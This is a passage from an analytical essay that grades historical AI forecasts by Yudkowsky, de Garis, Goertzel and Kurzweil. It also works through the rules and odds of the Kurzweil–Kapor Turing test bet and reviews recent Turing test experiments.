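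Like the seven misses that Anissimov picked from Kurzweil's chapter on 2009, Garfinkel's examples can't give a success rate, but they do show that Yudkowsky's early dates were far too soon. His age is a decent excuse for those dates, but he held the belief behind them for longer. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky still thought in 2005 that a very small team could build AGI if its theory was good enough, and his disavowal doesn't cover that belief.

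### De Garis's billion neurons

In 1993 de Garis set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He called the project CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machines that were to run it. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update at every clock tick, each following fixed rules based on its own state and its neighbours' states. *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) explains how to grow a neural network in one.

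Each nerve fibre starts as a short trail of cells. Signals travel down the middle of the trail, and when one reaches the end, it makes the trail extend, turn or split. Where two trails collide, they form a synapse, the junction between neurons. De Garis wrote the rules for this by hand, about 11,000 for a flat grid and more than 140,000 for a three-dimensional one. An evolutionary program developed the sequences of growth signals. It grew a network from each sequence in a population, measured how well the network did a set task, and bred new sequences from the best ones.

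This worked on a small scale, but slowly. An ordinary workstation needed 4.6 days to evolve a network of four neurons. A special machine from MIT could do it in under a minute. To estimate what similar machines could do in 2001, de Garis assumed that chips would double in both speed and density every two years. Over eight years, both would increase 16-fold, making the machines 16 × 16 = 256 times faster. At that speed, ten of them could evolve a billion neurons in about 19 months, and a hundred could do it in about two months.

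This calculation overstates the time left. De Garis wrote the paper in December 1995, so only six years remained. Six years give an 8-fold gain in each, or 64-fold overall, so the job would take four times as long as he calculated. Ten machines would need more than six years, and a hundred would need nearly eight months. He acknowledged that his times were lower limits, because they left out the time people would need to think.

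In another summary of the project, de Garis thought it might be possible to evolve a thousand neurons within about a year and a million within five. That schedule would have left almost no time for the last thousandfold increase, for which he was counting on nanoscale electronics.

In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1997 seminar abstract, de Garis said his group had already made circuits containing 10 million neurons and still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. By 1999, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, he was calling the billion the "original aim" and said the new machine would hold at most 40 million, or 4 per cent of it. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) gave the same limit but added that the billion was "still reachable if we really want".

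The machine could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second, while the MIT machine took up to 69 minutes. Its memory could hold about 32,000 modules, which de Garis planned to use to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. A later version had room for about 75 million neurons. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, an article about the company that built it, reports that the machine was listed in the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records*.

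But these figures describe capacity. For each module, a person had to decide what it should do and specify the right output for every input. In a profile called *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel saw this as the main limitation, because many kinds of learning, such as learning to get along with other people, don't come with exact right answers.

It would also have taken a lot of work. De Garis hoped that Japan would pay 2,000 engineers to build a brain of 10 million modules between 2000 and 2005. That is 5,000 modules each, or about four every working day for five years. Faster chips would not have reduced this work, because even if the machine could evolve each module in a second, someone would still have to think of it and fit it in with the others.

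In January 2000 de Garis nevertheless expected artificial brains with 75 million neurons in 2001, more than 10 billion in about 2007 and a trillion in about 2011. These figures come from an article in The Age that Colvin (2000), in *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*, forwarded to a mailing list. The 2007 brain would be at about the level of "a village idiot". The number of neurons would have to double every ten months until 2007 and every seven months after that, much faster than the two-year doubling he had assumed for chips. At about the same time he told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away", so he evidently didn't think that enough neurons would make a mind.

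The project ended over money. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reproduced de Garis's account. The machine kept cutting off the power in Starlab's old building. It worked properly in the new one, but the chief executive hadn't paid the machine's designer in full, and the designer switched it off over the Internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001, when de Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month.

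De Garis maintained that brain building "could have happened in 2001/2002". Perhaps the robot kitten could have been built then, but the machine could hold less than a tenth of the billion neurons, even if the bill had been paid. In 2008 he received a Chinese grant of about $436,000 to build another artificial brain. He retired in 2010, before the date he had given for a trillion neurons.

### Can a conditional forecast fail?

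Goertzel had also run out of money in 2001. His company, Webmind, which was developing what he called "real AI", closed on 2 April. A week later, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that bankruptcy had been a danger from the start, because the first investment was only enough for a few months.

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk about reaching a positive Singularity, meaning one that turns out well for people, in ten years "if we really, really try". No Singularity had occurred by 2016, but he can argue that people didn't make the effort his prediction depended on.

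Goertzel's prediction was conditional, so strictly speaking it is wrong only if people really tried and the predicted result didn't follow within ten years. Nobody can say whether the condition was met, because he didn't specify how much money or how many researchers it required. It is also unclear when the ten years began. Investors and large companies started putting far more into AI around 2015. If that was the start of really trying, the ten years ended in 2025. If the start was the rush that followed ChatGPT in late 2022, they run until 2032.

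Yudkowsky's condition of a hundred million dollars a year was much better, since anyone can check it. Nobody gave him the money, so his own plan went untested, but the AI company DeepMind provides some indirect evidence. It lost about £300 million in 2017 and more in each of the next two years, and it had not brought about a Singularity four years later. This counts against Yudkowsky's belief that one well-funded team could solve the problem in four years, on which his date also depended, although he could fairly object that DeepMind wasn't using his design.

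A builder could avoid much of this by also estimating how likely the condition is. The overall chance of success is

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

Suppose a builder thinks a project has a 50 per cent chance of finishing by the target date with full funding, a 1 per cent chance without it, and a 5 per cent chance of getting the funding. The overall chance of finishing by that date is then about 3.5 per cent. The builder may sincerely believe the 50 per cent estimate, but anyone planning for the future needs the overall figure. People who repeat a target date usually leave out the condition, so they present the chance with full funding as the overall chance.

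By 2024 Goertzel's forecast no longer depended on a special effort. He told a conference in Panama that human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. The middle of that range is close to Kurzweil's date of 2029.

| Author | Year | Prediction and date | Condition | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within 30 years | None | Missed in 2023 |
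| Vinge | 1993 | The same, not before 2005 or after 2030 | None | Open |
| Moravec | 1974 | A trillion operations per second in about ten years | An Apollo-sized effort | Condition not met |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10 trillion for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Price trend continues | Both came true early |
| Moravec | 1998 | 100 trillion in cheap machines in the 2020s | Price trend continues | Came true in 2025, for a graphics card |
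| Moravec | about 1999 | Person-sized household robots by 2010 | None | Missed |
| Moravec | about 1999 | Robots with human intellect by 2040 | None | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Atom-by-atom nanotechnology by 2010 | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Singularity in 2005 (target) | $100 million a year | Condition not met |
| Yudkowsky's institute | 2001 | Its own superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 | Enough funding, no amount given | Did not happen |
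| De Garis | 1993 | A billion-neuron brain by 2001 (target) | None at first | Missed; the machine had room for 40 to 75 million |
| De Garis | 2000 | 10 billion neurons by about 2007, a trillion by about 2011 | None | Both missed |
| Goertzel | 2006 | Positive Singularity in ten years | "If we really, really try" | Did not happen; condition too vague to check |
| Goertzel | 2024 | Human-level AGI between 2027 and 2032 | None | Open |

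## What did Kurzweil predict for 2029, and where do those predictions stand?

Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 have three years left, so any assessment of them is provisional. His forecast that machines would create significant new knowledge has already come true in mathematics. Human-level intelligence by 2029 is plausible for work done at a computer, although his recent definitions require more than that. High-speed links between brains and computers are very unlikely by then, as is the near disappearance of jobs in factories, farming and transport.

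### The central claim

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil's main prediction for 2029 was that machines would routinely pass what looked like valid Turing tests, though people would still argue about whether the machines equalled "human intelligence in all of its diversity". He made a bolder claim in the same chapter, writing that "it is difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable."

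By 2005, Kurzweil had dropped the hedge. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) quotes him as expecting computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029". In his interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he again gave passing the Turing test as the milestone for 2029.

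More recently, Kurzweil has talked about AGI, which he defined in an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025) as the ability to do what an expert can do in every field, all at the same time. He called this "actually the same prediction" as the Turing test.

Passing the Turing test is not the same as meeting Kurzweil's definition of AGI. A machine could fool judges in conversation without being able to design a bridge. A machine could also meet his definition and fail the test. Kurzweil told TWiT that a machine would have to "dumb itself down" to pass, because nobody would mistake something that compares two books in 40 seconds for a person.

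The new definition is also much harder to satisfy, since no person is an expert in every field, so it is difficult to accuse him of weakening the prediction to keep its date. He has left himself some leeway, though, by telling The Guardian in June 2024 that for a few years after 2029 the best people might still beat machines at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. One commenter on the newsletter of Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, took Kurzweil's deadline to be 2032.

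### What he said in 2026

In January 2026 Kurzweil discussed his 2029 prediction on Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of the episode, quotes him as expecting systems in 2026 that "remind us of AGI" but don't convince people. He said people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". He had already told TWiT that he expected people to argue for about five years over whether machines had passed the Turing test, and that this period had begun.

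This is close to the opposite of what he wrote in 1999, when he expected the controversy to continue in 2029. Adding universal agreement to the forecast is strange, because machines could do everything he predicted while some philosophers still denied it.

In June, Moonshots released another conversation with Kurzweil, *Why AGI Is Close But Not Here Yet* (2026), recorded on 4 May. He reportedly named two gaps, in AI's understanding of physics and in household robots. In January he had expected robots to be washing dishes and tidying up by 2026 or 2027.

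Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI has become fairly ordinary. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that it was "starting to look like a conservative view". By June 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had moved his date for AGI to 2029, according to *Tracking the Singularity* in Diamandis's newsletter, Metatrends. Kurzweil likes to contrast current forecasts with those at a Stanford conference around 2000, where by his account the experts thought it would take a hundred years. (He told TWiT that several hundred people attended, and BBC Science Focus that 1,000 did.) If machines do reach human level around 2029, he'll deserve a lot of credit for predicting it in 1999.

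In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that his first book had predicted such machines for some time in the first half of the twenty-first century, although some accounts say he made the 2029 prediction in 1989.

### A milestone for the mid-2020s

Another of Marcus's readers complained that Kurzweil's prediction has no signs to check along the way, and asked what Kurzweil expected to see by, say, 2026. Kurzweil had already given an interim milestone in 2005, but he missed it.

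In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 scientists would have decoded many of the brain's specialised regions, though fewer than half. By 2005 he expected faster progress, with effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He told ACM Ubiquity that there would be "detailed mathematical models and computer simulations of all of the regions" by then, which would allow engineers to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

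Neuroscientists are still far from this. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a working model requires more than a wiring diagram. AI Impacts noted in 2015 that Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially but never showed how many years it would take to produce the software.

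The miss tells us less about 2029 than it might seem to, because language models learned from text and didn't need a simulated brain.

### Interim grades

The table covers the main predictions and some smaller ones. Kurzweil gave no test for most of them, so the tests in the last column are suggestions.

| Prediction, with the year he made it | Grade in December 2026 | What would settle it at the end of 2029 |
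|---|---|---|
| "Automated agents are learning on their own" (1999) | Mostly met | A leading system learns an unfamiliar profession without human examples or marking |
| Machines create "significant new knowledge" with little human help (1999) | Met in mathematics | For other sciences, a major confirmed discovery in which a machine chose the question and planned the tests |
| Few human capabilities that machines lack (1999) | On course for computer work, unlikely for physical work | Independent testers look for ordinary human tasks that machines fail, and find hardly any |
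| Expert ability in every field (2025) | On course for much intellectual work, unlikely for every field | Blind comparisons with experts in a random sample of occupations |
| "Everyone will accept" that AGI is here (2026) | Unlikely | At least 95 per cent agreement in surveys of AI researchers and the public |
| Models of every brain region by the mid-2020s (2005) | Missed | Already settled |
| Machines claim to be conscious and people largely believe them (1999) | Unlikely | A majority in national surveys says that existing AI is conscious |
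| Perfected high-bandwidth links to the brain (1999) | Unlikely | Healthy people can buy a link that beats speech and typing |
| "Almost no human employment" in production, farming and transport (1999) | Unlikely | Official figures show these sectors with under 2 per cent of the world's workers |
| More litigation over intellectual property (1999) | Met | Court filings compared with 1999 |
| Most communication involves no human (1999) | Too vague to grade | Nothing, unless graders first agree on a unit of communication |
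| A stable population of about 12 billion (1999) | Certain to fail | United Nations estimates |

### Learning and discovery

Kurzweil wrote that by 2029 machines would learn "without human spoon-feeding of information and knowledge". A language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of ordinary text, so nobody has to label the facts for it. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero needed even less human input. It started with only the rules of the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a human champion.

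Kurzweil told TWiT that language is harder than games like Go because a conversation has no win or loss to show whether an answer was good. Developers have therefore had people judge the outputs. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. "Mostly met" seems the right grade because people still choose much of the training material and design the exercises.

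He also predicted that computers would have read all available literature. They haven't, since many books have never been scanned, but AI companies' efforts to collect books have led to lawsuits. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over about 500,000 pirated books. Such lawsuits fit another prediction Kurzweil made in the same chapter, of "ever increasing levels of litigation" over intellectual property.

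Kurzweil's forecast that machines would create knowledge has held up best. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, another AI model, Fable, had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

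Elsewhere in science, the speed of research still depends on people and laboratories. AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but somebody has to test it before anyone knows whether it works. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists about AI. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

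### How close is human-level ability?

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and teams of models can work for much longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In several fields, doubts in 1999 that machines would do expert intellectual work by 2029 have proved wrong.

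AI models still get some questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

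The exam probably makes the models look a little worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. But what it tests matters for Kurzweil's definition, because clients expect an expert to be right about easy things nearly every time, and surveyors, radiologists and mechanics all depend on what they see.

Physical work is further behind. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and said that a remote human operator could guide it through chores it hadn't learned. If "every field" includes plumbing and nursing, three years looks very short. Even if it doesn't, a system that matched experts in 99 per cent of fields would still fall short of "every". A grader in 2029 who counts only work at a computer and allows a few exceptions may well mark the prediction correct, but a stricter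 grader will probably mark it wrong.

### Conscious machines

Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim emotional and spiritual experiences as wide-ranging as ours, and that these claims would be "largely accepted". Machines have made such claims for years. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published a conversation in which the company's LaMDA chatbot described itself as aware of its own existence. Lemoine believed the chatbot, and Google fired him.

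We can learn little about machines from that half of the prediction, because developers can train a chatbot to claim consciousness, deny it or say it doesn't know. For the half about belief, survey results depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about one adult in five thought some AI was already sentient. But Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that 67 per cent of 300 Americans attributed at least some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT.

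On the plainer question, belief would have to rise from about a fifth to well over half. Kurzweil thinks it will. According to TeamDay, he agrees that no test can prove consciousness but expects people to accept machines as conscious within a few years of their acting that way. Experience with AI companions makes this less far-fetched than it sounded in 1999. Legislators have been moving the other way, however. In 2024 Utah passed a law barring its government from granting AI legal personhood. Discussion of machines' rights is growing, which is all Kurzweil had predicted on that subject.

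### Links to the brain

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 direct neural pathways would be "perfected for high-bandwidth connection to the human brain", letting computers replace or assist functions such as long-term memory. He also predicted that a "range of neural implants" would be becoming available to improve perception, memory and reasoning. The Christian Science Monitor reported a stronger prediction in 1999, that most people would have implants in the 2020s.

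Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, said in January 2026 that 21 people were taking part in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. The participants have severe paralysis or similar conditions, and the implant lets them control a computer by thinking about movement. A rival, Synchron, had implanted its device in ten people.

The number of people with Neuralink's implant was doubling about every six months. If that continued until the end of 2029, roughly 6,000 people would have one. That would be a fine medical achievement, but far below the scale of a consumer product.

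The links are also slow. In 2023 Stanford researchers decoded 62 words a minute from the brain signals of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, with about a quarter of the words wrong when she used a large vocabulary. People talk at around 160 words a minute. Sending information into the brain is even harder. A retinal implant called PRIMA restored some reading vision in a trial of 38 people with macular degeneration, but its chip has only 378 pixels, far fewer than the high-resolution displays Kurzweil expected people to have in their eyes.

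He has quietly moved this prediction to the 2030s. He told TWiT in 2025 that AI would go inside our brains in that decade, without surgery, and TWiT's *Beyond AGI* quotes him as adding, "You won't have to wear anything." Current results from devices outside the skull are discouraging. In 2025 researchers at Meta tried to use brain activity to work out what people were typing. They got 32 per cent of the characters wrong with a magnetic scanner weighing about half a tonne, and 67 per cent wrong with electrodes on the scalp.

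Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity depends on these links, because he now defines the Singularity as the merger of people with AI. He told TWiT that it would make us a million times smarter. In January 2026, according to TeamDay, he spoke of becoming at least a thousand times more intelligent within ten years, and called that the Singularity too. The two figures are consistent if intelligence doubles every year from about 2025, since ten doublings give a thousandfold increase and twenty give a millionfold one. Nobody has shown that intelligence can double every year, or how to measure such a doubling.

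### Work

Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 there would be "almost no human employment in production, agriculture, and transportation." American factories employed about 17.3 million people in 1999 and 12.7 million in late 2025, and most of that decline came before 2010. Worldwide, about 890 million people worked in agriculture in 2022, roughly a quarter of all workers. If "almost no" means a tenth of today's level, these sectors would have to lose more than half of their remaining workers every year through 2029.

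The latest figures do not suggest a collapse on that scale. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman thought AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. It also estimated that construction tied to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above the trend.

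So far, AI has mostly threatened office jobs, while Kurzweil expected machines to replace factory and farm workers. This fits AI's uneven progress, since software that writes advertising copy spreads much faster than robots that pick fruit. He still expects enormous change. TeamDay quotes him saying in January that "we won't necessarily have jobs as such", and reports that he expects governments to pay everyone a basic income by the 2030s. He admitted that it was "really unclear" how people would cope.

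A lenient grader could give Kurzweil a little credit for his prediction about farming. Farming employs fewer than 2 per cent of American workers, but the share was already about 2.5 per cent when the book came out.

### Smaller predictions

Kurzweil's forecast that the human population would have levelled off at around 12 billion by 2029 can no longer come true. The population is now about 8.3 billion, and with some 130 million births a year, it would reach only 8.7 billion by the end of 2029 even if nobody died before then.

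His prediction that industry would widely use microscopic robots with the computing power of a human brain was just as inaccurate. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced programmable robots about a third of a millimetre long. Each robot has a tiny computer powered by light and can swim and sense temperature.

Other predictions are hard to get wrong. Kurzweil wrote that there would be many more lawyers than doctors in 2029, but the United States already had about a million lawyers and 800,000 doctors in 1999.

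Kurzweil's prediction that most communication would involve no human could already be true if a program fetching a web page counts as communication, though few readers in 1999 would have counted it. The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs produced 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024. He also predicted that most communication involving a person would be with a machine. That seems not to have happened yet. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, while WhatsApp alone carried around 100 billion.

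## Will the 2029 Turing test bet be won?

Kurzweil has roughly even odds of winning his bet with Kapor. Language models can already pass for people in short text conversations, but the bet requires a far longer test, and nobody seems to have run one under its rules. The result will depend partly on how a committee fills some gaps in those rules.

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out both men's positions in the first wager on Long Bets, a website where the Long Now Foundation records public bets about the distant future. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

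### Bodies and brains

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and feelings, and that most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down. A computer that learned by reading scanned books would lack this knowledge, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about physical and emotional life. Kapor accepted that a machine might win a quiz show, because that takes only stored facts. He also doubted that the brain is just an information processor, since hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought.

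Kurzweil agreed that the test was hard. He thought a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed one, but he expected engineers to build that by copying the brain. By his account, scientists had already reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also argued that its initial design can't be very complicated, because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He thought most of the brain's complexity comes from learning, so a machine with the right design could learn too, and then read everything people had written.

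Language models were built without copying a brain, and their training is much closer to the book learning that Kapor thought would fail. If one of them passes, Kapor will have been wrong about how much people leave unwritten. This was always the weakest part of his argument, because people write constantly about pain, embarrassment and the smell of rain, and a machine doesn't have to feel these things to talk about them in a text-only test.

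### Twenty-four hours of interviews

*A Wager on the Turing Test* sets out the 2002 rules. The committee in charge consists of Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third member whom those two choose. It picks three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. The foils and one computer are meant to seem as human as possible, and any of them may give a made-up life story.

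Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, so one trial involves eight hours of interviews per judge and 24 hours in total. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, inside or outside the body, which presumably stops a judge from running the answers through an AI detector.

The judges then label every candidate human or machine, and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

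- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of the three it receives, equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils.

A computer can meet the first condition but fail the second. In this example, each judge knows that there is only one computer and gives rank 1 to the candidate they think is the computer.

| | Computer | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
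| Judge 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only Judge 3 identifies the computer, so the computer has fooled two of the three judges. But it also needed to match the median rank of two foils, and its median equals Ana's but is lower than Ben's and Cal's. If Judge 1 had put the computer third and Ben second, Ben's median would also have been 2 and the computer would have passed.

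The second condition is surprisingly strict. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that the judges can only rank the four candidates at random. Each judge then has a 3/4 chance of accusing somebody else, and the chance of fooling at least two of them is

(3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) = 27/32

or 84 per cent. Counting all the possible rankings gives a chance of 9/16, or 56 per cent, of meeting the second condition. A machine that meets the second also meets the first if the judges accuse whoever they rank lowest. So a perfect imitator would fail 44 per cent of its trials.

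A full session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, though the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. He needs the computer to pass only one session. The table gives a perfect imitator's chances, assuming three independent trials per session.

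| Trials it must pass | One session | At least one of three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 92% | more than 99% |
| Two of three | 59% | 93% |
| All three | 18% | 44% |

The committee could therefore decide much of the bet's outcome before the test begins. A machine that seemed *more* human than the foils, as has already happened in shorter tests, would have better odds than these.

### Five minutes, then fifteen

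In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested four systems on 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. They tested two of the systems both with and without a persona prompt, which instructed the system to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

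| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more than half the time, the rate expected from random guessing, so it seemed more human than the people it was up against. It did so mainly by playing the part of a person. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew.

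Interrogators had five minutes to split between two conversations, or about two and a half minutes each, and the bet allows 48 times as long. Jones and Bergen (2026) answered part of this objection in the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which adds a second experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59 per cent of games, and LLaMa in 56 per cent. LLaMa's score was the same as before, which suggests that tripling the time did little to help the interrogators. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but that may reflect a difference between the two models.

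### The test that the machine failed

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, where the interrogator correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They set no time limit, put participants in supervised rooms at a New Zealand university, and excluded anyone who studied computer science or philosophy.

They also ran the game that Alan Turing used to introduce the idea in 1950, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Turing asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they do in that game. The interrogators went wrong far more often with the men than with the machines, identifying the men in only 16 of 37 games.

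Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but their own evidence for this is thin. The typical game with the computer took about 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed, and the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The difference is more likely due to the model and its prompt. The experiment used GPT-4-Turbo, which came out in 2023, and the prompt told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The experiment shows that a machine can fail badly when people have time to question it, but not how a 2026 model with a better prompt would do.

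### Longer games with newer models

The published experiment closest to the bet in length took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. But 47 per cent of the final verdicts were right, 44 per cent were wrong and the rest were undecided.

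The model also wrote its own role prompt, using the description of the game that the human players received. Bergen had doubted that models could work out for themselves how to seem human, so this removes one of the limits he saw in the earlier results.

In the long games, however, judges asked only about five questions on average and spent some of their time answering other people's. Under the bet's rules, a judge could ask dozens in two hours of continuous interview and follow up every suspicious reply. The sample was also small enough that the results are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

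Segersven and Henttonen recorded the judges' reasons for their decisions, which bear directly on Kapor's argument. Judges looked for signs of a body or physical surroundings 14 times, and did no better than chance. Looking for memories, emotions and tastes helped slightly. Style misled judges most, because they took slang and missing commas as signs of a human. Judges did best when they probed known weaknesses of language models, but they tried this only 24 times.

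An earlier test among rock climbers, by Segersven and a colleague, gives Kapor more support. The model got the climbers' slang and the facts of the sport right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. So Kapor's kind of question can work when the judge has a physical skill that few people write about well, and the committee is free to choose such judges.

Two other experiments changed the format of the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which all the participants judged one another. People still sometimes took the models for humans. In November 2026, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tried a harder kind of imitation in *Who are you?*. They built a system to impersonate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues.

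In ten rounds the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogator chose the system in seven. In another 20 rounds it competed with the real author, and the interrogator correctly chose the author in 13. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Imitating a known person is harder than anything the bet requires, because the computer in the bet can make up a person to play. But the rounds lasted ten minutes at most, the players had to discuss a set topic such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions off the topic, which a judge in 2029 would want to ask.

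### The dubious passes Kurzweil expected by 2019

In the 2019 chapter of his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, in tests that would not satisfy "knowledgeable observers". One such report came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance, and fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it might have helped him win $20,000 for his charity, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

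"Widespread" is harder to defend. There were two prominent claims in the five years before the deadline. Newspapers around the world covered Goostman, and in 2018 the chairman of Google's parent company said its telephone assistant, Duplex, passed the test when making appointments. "Weakly true" seems fair for 2019. The prediction describes 2025 and 2026 much better. Several passes were published in those years, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed at all.

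### A machine that will say it is human

Companies train their assistants to be helpful and honest, and to say that they are machines. A machine competing in the bet has to pretend to be human for two hours at a time. When Temtsin and colleagues were choosing a model, they asked each candidate whether it was a bot and whether it was a man or a woman, and rejected any that said they were bots or avoided the second question.

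The same training produces long, tidy and well-informed answers, which can give a machine away even when it lies about what it is. Jones and Bergen found that a lack of knowledge was among the most reliable clues that a player was human. Kurzweil told TWiT that besides playing dumb, a machine needs a consistent personality, and added that "we're getting there." Consistency is harder over two hours than over five minutes, since the judge can ask about an invented childhood again an hour later. In 2002 Kurzweil thought most people would also find it difficult to keep an invented history consistent, but the human foils can describe their own lives.

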